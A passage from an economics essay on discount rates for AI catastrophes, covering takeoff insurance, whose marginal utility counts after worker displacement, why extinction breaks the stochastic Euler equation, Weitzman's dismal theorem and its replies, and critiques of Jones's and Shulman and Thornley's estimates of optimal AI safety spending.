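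With γ at 4, an extra dollar just after the takeoff is worth $3.16 to the household, leaving aside ordinary growth and time preference. It would be worth 20 cents if valued at average consumption. The household wants assets that pay off in a takeoff, and publicly traded AI shares are the closest available. If the chance of a takeoff is 1% a year and there is no risk of extinction, AI shares sell for 26.5 times their dividends and other shares for 13.3 times. If the chance is 0.1% a year, the figures are 10.4 and 9.8. The parameters are illustrative, and real AI shares may be expensive because investors expect high profits, so their prices are weak evidence of how much displacement people fear.

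The same household might want to stop AI altogether. The formal proposition about this in *Hedging the Singularity* is wrong as written, as Chen says in the preface, but it holds without extinction risk. Suppose a takeoff has a 70% chance of more than doubling the household's consumption and a 30% chance of lowering it by a quarter, while output rises by half in both cases. If blocking AI cost nothing, a household with a γ of 5 would accept the gamble and one with a γ of 6 would refuse it. With full insurance, consumption would rise by 50% either way, and the household would accept whatever its γ. Part of the willingness to pay for restraint may therefore reflect a missing insurance market.

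### Whose marginal utility counts

A government that discounts the benefits of preventing displacement has to decide whose marginal utility to use. In the two-group example, $1 that arrives after displacement has these values today:

| Valued by the marginal utility of | Same average | Average up by half |
|---|---|---|
| The representative agent | $1.00 | $0.44 |
| The owners | $0.11 | $0.03 |
| Everyone, if each person gets an equal share | $3.22 | $3.21 |
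| The workers | $4.00 | $4.00 |

The case for using the representative agent is that governments can address inequality through taxes, so they can choose the projects that add most to total output and then share out the proceeds. *Hedging the Singularity* uses a version of the Kaldor-Hicks standard, which counts a change as efficient if the winners could compensate the losers, whether or not they do. If the average rises by half in the example, a tax of $100,000 on each owner would restore every worker to $50,000 and leave each owner with $175,000.

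After a big enough takeoff, even very wasteful compensation would work. In one of the paper's examples, output rises tenfold but the household's share falls so far that its consumption halves. If the government takes 30% of the owners' consumption and wastes 27% of what it collects, the household ends up 3.5 times as rich as it was before the takeoff.

Private firms are more likely to use the owners' values. *Deep Learning in the Sequence Space* (2025), for instance, assumes that firms discount at their shareholders' rates, weighted by the number of shares each holds. This makes sense for a company that acts for its shareholders. But in the displacement example, the owners value a dollar afterwards at 11 cents and the workers value it at 36 times as much. A government that took its discount rate from such firms would adopt the same weights, so the people with the most to lose from AI would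 have almost no influence on the rate.

A government that gives everyone's wellbeing equal weight would use the marginal utility of whoever receives the benefit. This approach follows most directly from the reason for discounting goods, but it requires comparing people's wellbeing and makes γ a judgement about inequality as well as risk. Officials would also need to predict who would benefit, which is harder for general safety research than for a wage-insurance fund.

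For displacement, the recipients' marginal utility is the better default. The representative agent's is a reasonable substitute only if the government will reliably compensate the losers, which is least likely if AI has also concentrated political power in the owners' hands. If people lost power but no consumption, every row of the table would keep its pre-catastrophe value and so omit the loss. Economists could express the loss as an equivalent fall in consumption, as Martin and Pindyck do with deaths, but they would need evidence of what people would pay to keep a say in how they are governed. It is hard to think of a source as informative for this as the extra wages people demand for dangerous work are for valuing deaths.

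## Extinction and the missing agent

For other catastrophes, such as displacement, the stochastic Euler equation could give a discount rate once officials had decided whose marginal utility of consumption to use. Extinction would leave nobody to consume anything, so there would be no marginal utility to use. The result would then depend on an arbitrary convention, and the two obvious conventions contradict each other.

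### Two conditions that fail

Let q be the probability that humanity is extinct by date t, and let U_x be whatever value an analyst assigns to that outcome. Expected wellbeing at date t is

(1 − q)·E[u(c_t) | survival] + q·U_x,

where the bar means "given". A person who buys a little of an asset that pays X gains (1 − q)·E[u′(c_t)X | survival] per unit from the futures that have survivors. To complete the Euler equation, the analyst must add the gain in the future that has none, which means multiplying X by the marginal utility of someone who does not exist. The equation needs a living person in every state, and extinction breaks that condition.

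Mitigation breaks the other condition, that probabilities stay fixed. A safety programme makes extinction less likely rather than delivering goods to an extinct world. Each unit of reduction in q raises expected wellbeing by E[u(c_t) | survival] − U_x, which contains neither a payoff nor a marginal utility. *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks* (Millner, 2013) shows that the best amount to spend on climate policy also depends on levels of utility when the spending changes the probability of catastrophe.

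Valuing a project with the stochastic Euler equation requires that someone be alive to receive the payoff and that the project leave the probabilities of outcomes unchanged. Preventing extinction breaks both conditions, but either can fail alone. A gold bar buried for use after extinction would break only the first, since burying it changes no probabilities. A programme that made a minor accident less likely would break only the second, and the resulting error would be tiny.

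For large catastrophes with survivors, we could avoid the second failure by treating prevention as an asset that restores whatever people would have lost, and valuing each restored dollar at the marginal utility of the person who gets it. The next table extends the earlier example, with a 1% chance of catastrophe, γ = 2 and no pure time preference.

| Loss of consumption | Value today of an extra dollar after the loss | Average value of each dollar that prevention restores | Value today of a certain dollar |
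|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4 | $2 | $1.03 |
| 90% | $100 | $10 | $1.99 |
| 99% | $10,000 | $100 | $101 |
| 99.9% | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $10,001 |

The values in every column rise without limit as the loss approaches 100%, so an analyst who treats extinction as one more row of this table will conclude that preventing it has infinite value.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed that E[M], the average of the stochastic discount factor, can be infinite even if consumption never reaches zero. Here E[M] is the amount of consumption people would give up today for one certain unit of consumption about two centuries from now. This result is known as the dismal theorem.

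In the lognormal formula, E[M] is finite because the analyst knows σ, the volatility of growth. Weitzman supposes instead that people must estimate σ from a limited number of observations, so they must average over many possible values, including very large ones. The logarithm of consumption then has a fat-tailed distribution, in which the probability of extreme outcomes shrinks only as a power of their size, while marginal utility grows exponentially as the logarithm of consumption falls.

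As the logarithm of consumption falls, the value of an extra dollar grows exponentially while the probability shrinks only as a power, so the growth in value eventually outweighs the fall in probability. If consumption is 10^−20 of today's level, its logarithm is twice as far below zero as if it were 10^−10. With enough evidence for the tail to shrink as the thirtieth power, the poorer future is about a billion times less likely, but with γ at 2, an extra dollar is worth 10^20 times as much there. The expected value of an extra dollar across all such futures is therefore infinite, and remains so with any finite amount of extra evidence.

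Read literally, the theorem implies that people should sacrifice almost everything today to provide for the future. Weitzman concludes more modestly that the choice of pure time preference may matter less than assumptions about how bad the worst outcomes could be. He lists "runaway computer systems" among a handful of dangers whose worst cases are comparable to those of climate change, but ranks climate change above them, partly on intuition. Weitzman (2011) later said he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular formulation.

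If consumption can reach zero, the argument doesn't need fat tails. Millner points out that any positive probability of zero consumption makes expected utility minus infinity when γ is 1 or more. This doesn't help advocates of AI safety, because a programme that cut the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.9% would leave expected utility at minus infinity. Only eliminating the risk altogether would change that, and no programme on offer would do so.

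### Replies to the theorem

Nordhaus (2009) replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Nordhaus (2010) added an example about willingness to pay in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. Suppose a killer asteroid might hit the Earth, and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, people should pay whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or one in 10^1,000,000. Societies tolerate tiny risks of total ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive, so the utility formula must be wrong near zero consumption.

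Millner doubts that small budgets show what a whole society would pay. A few extremely risk-averse people can bring total welfare down to minus infinity, even if every individual regards ruin as only finitely bad. But this requires a population whose risk aversion has no upper limit. Any finite number of people with finite losses have a finite total loss, so the objection does not refute the asteroid example.

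Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, points out that zero consumption usually means death, which should make marginal utility very large but not infinite. He suggests capping marginal utility at a level based on the value of a statistical life (VSL), or on some multiple of the VSL if future generations would be lost too.

The effect of a cap is easy to see in Pindyck's simple climate model, where warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level. Pindyck compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of T, both with about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. With γ at 2, no discounting and no growth, a certain future dollar is worth $13 today under the thin-tailed distribution and an infinite amount under the fat-tailed one. Under the same formulas, a cap has these effects:

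| Marginal utility stops rising when the loss of consumption reaches | Thin-tailed risk | Fat-tailed risk |
|---|---|---|
| 86% | $11.2 | $9.0 |
| 91% | $12.6 | $12.8 |
| 94% | $13.0 | $17.0 |
| 99% | $13.0 | $63 |
| 99.9% | $13.0 | $298 |
| Never | $13.0 | infinite |

Pindyck is right that any cap removes the infinity, and a low enough cap even makes the fat-tailed risk the less serious of the two. But the table also supports Weitzman, who anticipated this reply and objected that the resulting number would depend on "artificial constraints or parameters that we really do not understand". Raising the cap from a 94% loss to a 99.9% loss multiplies the value of a certain dollar by more than 17, and an analyst could not use consumption data to choose the cap.

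Millner reaches a similar conclusion with a smooth utility function whose slope stays finite at zero consumption. The value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption changes by a factor of about 100 million as one parameter of the function rises from 0.001 to 1, and is fairly stable above that. Limits on utility still make policy choices less fragile, because a sufficiently unlikely catastrophe can no longer reverse the ranking of two policies. But choosing the limit is a judgement about how bad the catastrophe would be.

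Other critics accept that the price is infinite but deny that this matters. Millner explains their argument that an infinite value for the first dollar sent to the future means only that people should send more than one. Suppose consumption at a later date will equal today's, except for a 1% chance that it will be zero. With γ at 2 and no time preference, the first dollar set aside is infinitely valuable, yet the best amount to set aside is only about 13% of today's consumption. If the chance is 0.1%, it is about 6%.

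This reply works for a famine, where the store would feed people who otherwise had nothing. Millner objects that climate policy cannot guarantee such a transfer, since terrible outcomes may remain possible whatever people spend. Extinction poses a more basic problem, because nobody would be left to use the store.

### A floor that stands for death

Weitzman also needed a finite answer and obtained one by setting a floor under consumption, called D for "death". The floor depends on a number λ, the VSL as a multiple of consumption, through

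D = [1 + (γ − 1)λ]^(−1/(γ−1)).

Martin and Pindyck later used this formula to convert deaths into lost consumption. With γ at 2 and λ at 100, roughly what studies of individual risk suggest, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption. Weitzman thinks λ should be much higher if it represents the value of civilisation, and he also tries 1,000.

The result depends heavily on the choice of λ. Weitzman calculates that with λ at 1,000 and a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe, people would give up about 83% of present consumption to avoid it. In this example, γ is 2 and there is no discounting, so the share they would give up is qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the probability of catastrophe. That share is 33% if λ is 100 and 98% if λ is 10,000. As λ grows, the share approaches 100% and the dismal theorem returns. The result therefore depends on a value of survival that comes from outside the Euler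 equation.

In Weitzman's utility function, wellbeing is zero at every level of consumption below D, so an extra dollar there is worth nothing. Oddly, when calculating E[M], Weitzman instead gives that dollar the value it has at the floor, about $10,000 if λ is 100.

### When nobody is left to value a payoff

Economists who study AI and financial markets have chosen the value of zero. In Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, which the pair revised in July 2026, investors expect that after some uncertain date T their assets will no longer affect anyone's wellbeing. The stochastic discount factor is

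M = e^(−δt) u′(c_t)/u′(c₀) if t is no later than T, and M = 0 if t is after T.

Finance theory normally rules out a zero value for M, because an asset that paid only in a state where M is zero would be free. Andrews and Farboodi allow it because nobody could use the payoff in that state.

T can be reached through extinction or through a post-scarcity economy, in which everyone can consume without limit. An extra dollar is worthless after extinction because there is nobody to receive it, and worthless in a post-scarcity economy because nobody needs it. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, called these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and concluded that asset prices cannot be used to distinguish them.

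The equivalence is exact only if abundance is unlimited. With γ at 2, if everyone became a hundred times richer, an extra dollar would still be worth as much to them as a hundredth of a cent is now. That is close enough to zero to make little difference to the price of a bond.

In the earlier example, the economy is equally likely to stagnate or grow. One asset pays $100 for certain, and the other pays $200 only if the economy stagnates. We can now add some chance of extinction or unlimited abundance, reducing the probabilities of stagnation and growth equally.

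| Chance of extinction | Chance of abundance | Price of the certain $100 | Price of the stagnation asset | Ratio of the prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | $72 | $100 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 0% | $65 | $90 | 1.38 |
| 0% | 10% | $65 | $90 | 1.38 |
| 10% | 10% | $58 | $80 | 1.38 |

A policy that replaced a 10% chance of extinction with a 10% chance of unlimited abundance would be among the best in history, but it would not move either price. Both assets lose value as the combined chance of the two outcomes rises, and they lose it in the same proportion. For payoffs X and X′ due at the same date, the probability that M is positive cancels:

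E[MX]/E[MX′] = E[MX | M > 0]/E[MX′ | M > 0].

The ratio therefore depends only on what investors expect if neither extreme outcome occurs. Andrews and Farboodi use this to test whether beliefs about the extremes alone could explain how bond yields moved around AI releases, and find that they could not.

That test is less clear-cut if extinction is more likely in some ordinary futures than in others. Suppose the entire 10% chance of extinction is subtracted from the chance of high growth, leaving a 50% chance of stagnation and a 40% chance of growth. The certain $100 is then worth $68, the stagnation asset is still worth $100, and the ratio rises to 1.48. But the ratio would also be 1.48 if extinction were impossible and the chance of stagnation were 56%. We can therefore infer the odds of stagnation against growth from the ratio, but not the chance of extinction.

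One person's death is different because other people remain. People buy life insurance, which pays out only after they die, because their families can spend the money. Martin and Pindyck allow for this in their general formula for the VSL, which includes the marginal utility of wealth both while its owner is alive and after the owner dies. Extinction leaves no heirs, so a marginal utility of zero is much easier to defend after extinction than after one person's death.

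### Opposite signs for the same event

The two conventions differ most when a catastrophe kills everyone. In the example with a 1% chance of catastrophe, a certain dollar was worth $10,001 when the catastrophe destroyed 99.9% of consumption. If the catastrophe instead kills everyone and a dollar is worth nothing afterwards, the same dollar is worth 99 cents. Andrews and Farboodi note that extinction differs in this way from the kind of rare disasters Barro studied, which make safe assets more valuable.

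The next table applies both conventions to a 1% chance of extinction, with consumption otherwise unchanged. In the middle column, extinction counts as a fall to 1% of today's consumption, close to Weitzman's floor. The last two rows concern a claim that pays $1 only if humanity is extinct.

| | Extinction as extreme poverty | Extinction as the absence of people |
|---|---|---|
| Value today of a dollar after extinction | $10,000 | $0 |
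| Value today of a certain dollar | $100.99 | $0.99 |
| Covariance between extinction and M | +98.99 | −0.0099 |
| Claim valued at the risk-free rate | $1.01 | $0.0099 |
| True price of the claim | $100 | $0 |

Under the first convention, the covariance is positive, so the claim should be discounted at a rate far below the risk-free rate. Under the second, the covariance is negative and the claim is worthless, so no finite discount rate is high enough. The event and its probability are the same in both columns. Premise 3 would require a covariance of zero. That happens only if a dollar after extinction is worth exactly as much as a dollar is worth on average if people survive, and there is no reason to assume it is.

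The second convention better describes what a financial asset is worth, because people have no use for money that arrives after everyone is dead. But it does not follow that preventing extinction is worthless. Prevention lets people survive rather than giving them money after extinction, and people today would pay a great deal for that.

Changing the measure of consumption does not justify premise 3 either. Consumption per person is undefined after extinction because it would be zero divided by zero. Millner calls it "manifestly absurd" to consider zero consumption without allowing for a change in population. Total consumption is well defined, but it is zero after extinction, so in the example its correlation with extinction is −1. If analysts look only at futures with survivors, the covariance is trivially zero, but the benefit they were trying to value is also zero because extinction never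 happens in those futures.

The correlation between extinction and the consumption of a representative agent is therefore undefined, and calling it zero presents a missing number as a finding. The analyst needs the difference in utility between living and not existing, E[u(c_t) | survival] − U_x, measured in today's dollars. The Euler equation cannot supply this difference, because adding the same constant to utility in every future with survivors leaves u′, M and every asset price unchanged but can give survival any value, depending on the constant chosen.

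## Valuing survival directly

Extinction takes away all the wellbeing people would otherwise have had, so an analyst can value that wellbeing directly instead of looking for a marginal utility that doesn't exist. The resulting condition is about as simple as the Euler equation and does not include the correlation between catastrophes and consumption.

### The condition for spending on safety

Let x be the amount each person spends on safety today, and q(x) the probability that humanity is extinct by date t. Let V be the wellbeing that a person alive at date t can expect over the rest of their life, with extinction counted as zero. Someone with income y then chooses x to maximise

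u(y − x) + e^(−δt) (1 − q(x)) E[V],

where E averages over the futures in which humanity survives. An extra dollar of safety spending costs u′(c₀) in wellbeing today, where c₀ is y − x, and lowers the probability of extinction by −q′(x). Spending should rise until the two sides balance:

u′(c₀) = −q′(x) · e^(−δt) · E[V].

Jones bases the model of AI safety spending on this condition. The condition allows for spending that changes probabilities, and it does not require anyone to receive a payoff after extinction. Dividing by u′(c₀) converts the benefit into today's dollars. If surviving past a danger ten years away is worth $9 million to each person today, a programme that reduces the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth $90 per person.

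### Why future marginal utility cancels

The condition can also take the form of an asset price. The VSL at date t is V/u′(c_t), the wellbeing at stake divided by the wellbeing from a dollar at that date. Multiplying it by the stochastic discount factor gives

E[M × VSL] = E[e^(−δt) · u′(c_t)/u′(c₀) · V/u′(c_t)] = e^(−δt) E[V]/u′(c₀).

The marginal utility of a future dollar, u′(c_t), appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The remaining discount is pure time preference plus the yearly chance that some other disaster would have ended humanity anyway.

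The earlier example, in which consumption in ten years is equally likely to be the same as today or 50% higher, shows what happens. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, values a year of life in the United States at about six times annual consumption, which is $240,000 for someone who consumes $40,000. With γ at 2 and no pure time preference, the formula gives these values:

| | Stagnant future | Richer future |
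|---|---|---|
| Value of a year of life, in dollars at that date | $240,000 | $570,000 |
| Value today of an extra dollar | $1.00 | $0.44 |
| Value today of a year of life | $240,000 | $253,000 |

People in the richer future would pay more than twice as many dollars for a year of life, but each dollar is worth less than half as much to them. These effects nearly cancel, leaving the year of life worth slightly more because richer people enjoy it a little more.

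Premise 3 is false here because the dollar benefit of survival has a consumption beta of about 2.1. The correct present value is $247,000. Discounting the expected benefit of $405,000 at the risk-free rate gives $292,000, which is 19% too high. Discounting today's $240,000 at the same rate gives $173,000, which is 30% too low.

A high beta is compatible with a low final rate because the benefit grows. Suppose the VSL is proportional to consumption to the power γ. With the typical values from the lognormal formula, the VSL has a beta of 2 and a discount rate of 5.08%, but its expected value grows by 4.08% a year. The difference is δ, which is 1%. Changes in the VSL offset changes in marginal utility separately in every state, so the result also holds with rare disasters and an equity premium of any size.

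Valuing survival directly also removes most of the problem with a catastrophe that strikes a world made rich by AI. For a loss of goods, moving the danger from the slow-growth world to the fast-growth one, while keeping the average probability the same, reduced the value of prevention by 44%. If the catastrophe is extinction, the same change raises that value by about 3%.

Cropper and Sussman conclude in *Valuing Future Risks to Life* that people discount future risks to themselves at the consumption rate of interest. This sounds different because the rate applies to the amount a person will be willing to pay when the danger arrives. If that amount has grown by then, a calculation that uses today's VSL needs a lower rate.

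### How fast the VSL rises with income

The cancellation depends on how quickly the VSL grows. Let ε be its income elasticity. If consumption grows steadily at rate g, the VSL grows at εg, while the value of a future dollar falls at δ + γg. The right rate for discounting today's VSL is therefore

δ + (γ − ε)g.

With δ at 1% and γ at 2, the rates are:

| Income elasticity of the VSL | No growth | 2% growth | 10% growth |
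|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 4% | 16% |
| 1 | 1% | 3% | 11% |
| 2 | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If ε equals γ, growth makes no difference. If the VSL starts at $10 million, ε is 1 and AI raises growth to 10%, preventing a death in ten years is worth $3.3 million today instead of $9.0 million.

In theory, ε should be at least as large as γ. When consumption rises by 1%, marginal utility falls by γ percent, which raises u/u′ by the same percentage, and utility itself rises a little. Lashkari writes the result as

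ε = γ + c/VSL,

where the VSL is for one year of life. If that year is worth six years' consumption, the last term is one-sixth, so a γ of 2 implies an ε of about 2.2. But Lashkari puts measured elasticities at 0.5 to 1, which would imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8.

Other measurements mostly agree with that range. *Is Survival a Luxury Good?* (Hammitt, Liu and Liu, 2022) reports that studies of extra pay for dangerous work generally give 0.5 to 1, while surveys that compare respondents with different incomes often give less than 0.5. *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Masterman and Viscusi, 2018) reports an elasticity of about 1.0 in poorer countries but only 0.55 in richer ones. That pattern gives some reason to doubt that the elasticity will be high in a world enriched by AI.

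Hammitt and colleagues cite Louis Kaplow's 2005 paper for the theoretical requirement that ε exceed relative risk aversion, γ. Kaplow's puzzle is that estimates of γ are usually above 1, often far above it, while estimates of ε are usually below 1.

### Possible explanations

People may be less risk-averse than financial models assume. *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities* infers γ from how people change their working hours when their wages or other income change. Across thirty-three studies, the average estimate is 1. With that value, the VSL formula predicts an ε of about 1.2, not far above the measured range.

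A society's VSL may also rise faster over time than comparisons between rich and poor people suggest. Hammitt and colleagues cite an American study covering 1940 to 1980, which implies an elasticity of 1.5 to 2, and surveys in Chengdu in 2005 and 2016, which imply an elasticity of 3. Growth over time is what matters for discounting.

Hammitt and colleagues used the extra pay for risky jobs to estimate the VSL in Taiwan for each year from 1982 to 1997. It rose fivefold while household earnings rose by 60%, which implies an elasticity of about two to five. But a worker's VSL depends partly on which job the worker chose, and jobs changed a great deal in those years. The researchers therefore calculated a VSL for each worker and compared it with household income and other characteristics, which lowered the elasticity to between 0.65 and 0.91. They warn that the American estimate has the same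 weakness as their first estimate.

The formula may also be too simple. It treats income as fixed, but people can work more after a financial shock. Evans and Smith show in *Measuring How Risk Tradeoffs Adjust With Income* that such responses affect both γ and the elasticity, and that commitments such as a mortgage limit these responses. Their model explains some of the gap. *Risk Aversion and the Value of Risk to Life* (2004) drops the assumption that lifetime wellbeing is a simple sum over years, so its model allows for aversion to risk about how long one lives. This extended model fits the data better, and in it γ alone no longer determines how the VSL changes with income.

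Whichever explanation is right, combining a γ of 2 with an ε of 1 strangely implies that being alive gives people less wellbeing as they get richer. The wellbeing at stake in a death is the VSL multiplied by marginal utility, so with these values it is inversely proportional to consumption. After ten years of 10% growth, being alive would give people 63% less wellbeing than it does today. The 11% rate in the table comes entirely from that assumption. It is much more likely that γ is lower, that ε is higher over time, or that the formula leaves something out.

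A rate close to δ is therefore the better default for a government concerned with wellbeing. A government that follows measured willingness to pay could still defend a higher rate, but it would have to accept that a death in a rich future counts for less than a death today.

### Accepting extinction risk in exchange for growth

Lowering γ to fit the measured elasticities would have large effects elsewhere. Jones's 2023 paper models how long society should use an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones compares the wellbeing from more consumption with the value of the lives at risk. In the model, society should stop once a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

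| γ | Years of use | Consumption at the end, relative to today | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With γ at 1, the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches ten only after a 55-fold increase in consumption. With γ at 2, it rises linearly with consumption and reaches ten after a 57% increase. A lower γ therefore brings the theory closer to the evidence on the VSL, but it also makes people willing to run much larger risks for growth. Even with γ at 1, though, society should not use the AI at all if the yearly risk is 2%. In a second model, where the risk comes all at once, any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable in return for unlimited consumption if γ is 1 or below, a result Jones calls unappealing.

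Putting more weight on the future can lower or raise the extinction risk that society should accept. In the second model, with γ at 2, society should accept a risk of up to 7.1% if AI would make consumption unlimited. Lowering the discount rate on future wellbeing by 1.45 percentage points reduces that limit to 3.1%. But if AI would also halve the ordinary death rate, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. Jones holds the birth rate constant, so halving the death rate also makes the population grow faster.

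### How much to spend

The 2025 paper takes the development of AI as given and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Jones assumes that spending can remove only part of the extinction risk, and that each further dollar removes less than the one before. The probability of extinction is

q(x) = (1 − m)q₀ + m·q₀·e^(−αx),

where q₀ is the risk without any spending, m is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α measures how well the spending works. Jones sets α by asking what share of the removable risk would disappear if society spent a whole year's GDP on safety.

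| | Baseline | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of the risk that spending can remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of removable risk eliminated by one year's GDP | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of remaining life, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Years until the risk | 10 | 5 to 20 |

The figure of 180 is a VSL of $10 million divided by annual consumption of $56,000. Jones sets γ to 2 and δ to about 1%, and gives no weight to future generations. Jones also reduces the value of life to allow for ageing, since a 40-year-old with forty years left today will have only thirty left if the risk arrives ten years from now. This lowers the benefit by 25%, equivalent to an extra discount rate of nearly 3% a year. A government that counted everyone alive at the later date, including people not yet born, would have no reason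 to make this reduction.

In the baseline case, Jones finds that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which would eliminate two-thirds of the removable risk and leave a 0.67% chance of extinction. Across ten million simulations, the best budget averages 8.1% of GDP. It is zero in 33.1% of the simulations, mostly where the risk is small and spending does little to reduce it. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones still gave an average slightly above 8% in January 2026 and said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

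However, the baseline budget costs about four times what its benefit is worth. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It lowers extinction risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 per person at a VSL of $10 million, even before discounting. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version. Jones measures spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life as a multiple of one year's consumption, so the benefit is ten times too large relative to the cost.

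When the cost is counted in all ten years, the first dollar of safety spending at the baseline brings about 42 cents of benefit, and the best budget is zero. It is also zero in more than four-fifths of the simulated cases. Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP is worthwhile in most scenarios therefore does not hold for extinction risks of 0% to 2%.

It is much stronger for higher risks. Because the error is a factor of ten, the published budgets for a danger ten years away are correct for risks ten times as large. In a survey that Jones cites, the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. The next table starts from a risk of 10%. Except for the figure for a higher δ, Jones published all its figures for a 1% risk.

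| Assumption | Best yearly budget, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| 10% risk, other baseline values | 15.8% |
| Risk of 5% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 20% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| One year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% |
| δ of about 5% | 11.4% |
| Future people count as much as two more present populations | 29.5% |

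Halving the risk reduces the budget more than raising δ from 1% to 5% does. Jones also ran simulations in which the risk ranges from 0% to 10%. After the correction, some spending is worthwhile in roughly half of those simulations.

### Lashkari's objections

Lashkari, who discussed the paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, calls it "admirably bold" but doubts several of its inputs, including the effect of spending. If a 1% increase in spending lowered the risk by 0.01% of its value, the condition would justify spending only about $1,000 per person. The baseline budget is 16% of an income of $86,000, or almost $14,000. It is higher because the assumed formula for q(x) makes spending much more effective, and nobody has the data to estimate that formula.

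Lashkari also questions the probabilities, because the surveyed researchers may have biases such as overconfidence or sensitivity to how a question is framed. Lashkari quotes critics who say that organisations worried about existential risk funded and phrased the survey. These doubts matter more after the correction, because large budgets now depend on risks of around 5% or more. A planner who is averse to ambiguity might respond by choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible probability, which would usually mean spending more.

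Another objection is that Jones treats developing AI and making it safe as separate decisions. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how fast companies develop AI. Reducing the risk would then delay AI's benefits, a loss that a safety budget measured as a share of GDP leaves out. People will also learn more about the danger as they adopt AI. A model with a single decision cannot show the value of waiting for that information, or of keeping the option to stop.

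Finally, Lashkari asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. The VSL reflects only risks to individuals while the rest of humanity carries on, so it omits anything people would pay to ensure that humanity has a future. Jones acknowledges a similar problem in the 2023 paper, which treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think the first is worse.

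### A cheaper set of programmes

Shulman and Thornley start from particular measures instead of a formula for the effect of spending. These include vaccine development, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens, steps to prevent nuclear war and AI safety research. They expect all the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

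Because a catastrophe on their definition kills at least five out of every nine people, this would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used for 2021, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit comes after ten years. Even at a discount rate of 7%, the benefit is worth $646 billion today, 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

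They consider a reduction of 0.5 percentage points more realistic. With that reduction, a VSL of $11.8 million and a discount rate of 3%, the benefit is more than twenty times the cost.

These results seem to conflict with the best budget of zero in Jones's corrected baseline because the two calculations make very different assumptions about how much the first dollars reduce risk. The $400 billion is about 1.3% of one year's American GDP. In Jones's baseline, spending that share would lower the risk by less than 0.005 percentage points, which is less than a twentieth of the reduction Shulman and Thornley assume. The comparison is rough because Shulman and Thornley cover nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI. Still, a formula fitted to the effect of spending a whole year's GDP can easily miss cheap measures that work well.

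AI safety research and governance account for at most $10 billion of their total. At a VSL of $7 million and a discount rate of 7%, that spending would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. To defend their estimate for the whole list, Shulman and Thornley ask us to imagine many worlds consistent with the evidence and consider whether the programmes would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. The claim that they would seems modest, but it is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on it. At their lower VSL, the programmes pass at any discount rate up to about 12% if they reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but fail even without discounting if they reduce it by only 0.03.

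### When the risk is near

The discount rate matters little in these calculations because the danger is close in time. The next table shows how many times more a given reduction in risk is worth at a 1% discount rate than at higher rates. The 11% column corresponds to 10% growth and a VSL that rises only in proportion to income. The last column gives the best budget in Jones's model for a 10% extinction risk, with the cost counted in every year.

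| Years until the risk | 1% compared with 5% | 1% compared with 11% | Best yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times | 28% of GDP |
| 10 | 1.5 times | 2.6 times | 15.8% |
| 20 | 2.2 times | 6.6 times | 5.9% |
| 30 | 3.2 times | 17 times | – |

The annual budget is smaller when the risk is further away, mainly because society can spread its spending over more years. Total spending is 1.4 years of GDP if the risk is five years away, 1.6 if it is ten years away and 1.2 if it is twenty years away.

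For a danger ten years away, choosing a discount rate of 1% instead of 5% has about the same effect as raising the VSL from $10 million to $15 million, the highest value in Jones's simulations. Even the answer to the puzzle about income elasticity changes the value by less than a factor of three over that period. That answer would matter far more for a programme meant to prevent extinction in the 2050s, especially if AI had made the economy grow at 10% a year until then.

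## Extinction risk inside the discount rate

If we value survival directly, what remains of the discount rate is pure time preference plus the yearly chance that some other disaster ends humanity first. This chance has the same effect as impatience because it gives people less reason to invest in a future they may not have. Whether it also weakens the case for preventing extinction depends mainly on whether the danger returns every year or ends once people survive it.

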